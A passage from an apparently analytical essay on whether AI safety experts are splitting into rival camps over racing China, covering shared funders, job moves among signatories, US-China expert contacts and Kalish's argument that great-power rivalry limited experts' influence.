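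Both sides also fund some of the same work. Transformer's main funder is the former Open Philanthropy, which the forum post about winning the race tentatively placed among those who want to beat China. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* discloses that the Future of Life Institute also donates to its publisher. This overlap would be surprising if the field had divided into two closed networks, though two funders can support the same publication without agreeing or even speaking to each other.

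The lists of signatories also show how often people change jobs:

| | Employer in 2023 | Employer in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| John Schulman | OpenAI | Thinking Machines |
| Dawn Song | University of California, Berkeley | Meta |
| Anca Dragan | University of California, Berkeley | Google |
| Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI | Safe Superintelligence |

All four signed both the extinction statement and the pacing letter, so while their moves spread ideas between companies and universities, they don't show that people move between groups with different loyalties. Dean Ball's career is better evidence of that. He helped draft the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, which describes a race for global dominance, and later joined OpenAI and signed the pacing letter. He said he didn't know whether a slowdown would become necessary, but that it would be negligent not to have a plan for one.

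Other ties link experts from different countries who belong to the same camp. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026) reports that Tegmark and Xue Lan, the institute's dean, spoke at an event in Washington in April 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders chaired it, and the speakers called for stronger international cooperation. An American and a Chinese expert may find it easier to work on that with each other than with a compatriot who wants to win the race.

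These examples make a complete split unlikely, but they don't show how common such ties are. A count of shared authors, grants and job moves would be more informative if it compared ties within each camp with ties between the camps. Researchers would also have to repeat the count over several years, because a field with hundreds of links between its camps could still be dividing if it used to have thousands.

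### Great-power competition and the experts' influence

Even a united group of experts might struggle to influence governments that see AI as a way to gain power. Kalish (2025), in *Existential Risk*, argues that this happened in the United States and China between 2015 and 2024. He thinks that the AI safety movement had many features of an epistemic community, but that competition between the great powers limited its influence.

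Kalish says the Biden administration was at first open to safety regulation, but political divisions, pressure to deregulate and the desire to use AI for strategic advantage then sidelined it. China's government supported AI ethics principles and involved experts in its institutions, but prioritized ideological conformity and national security. If Kalish is right, American experts who settled their differences over China would still face a government seeking strategic advantage from AI.

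His explanation fits the way American policy changed in 2025, but a comparison of two rivals can't show how much influence the experts would have had without the rivalry. There were other obstacles too. Someone involved in the movement's early political work replied to Tegmark that the movement did so little practical politics between 2022 and 2024 mainly because Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, had collapsed. Bankman-Fried had been one of the movement's major funders. That explanation has nothing to do with China, although it comes from a participant who may overestimate the importance of events they experienced directly.

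Later events also complicate Kalish's argument. The American government suspended two of Anthropic's models in June 2026 and agreed to discuss AI with China in September, while competing with China throughout. Competition evidently doesn't prevent every safety measure, but it may favour those that protect a country without reducing its lead.

Disagreement among experts can make that selection easier, because a government can choose the advice it already likes. An administration that wants to beat China can find respected safety experts who support chip controls and disregard those who say a race is too dangerous. It can even accept only part of one expert's advice, as Trump did when he agreed with Amodei about the lead but not about pacing.
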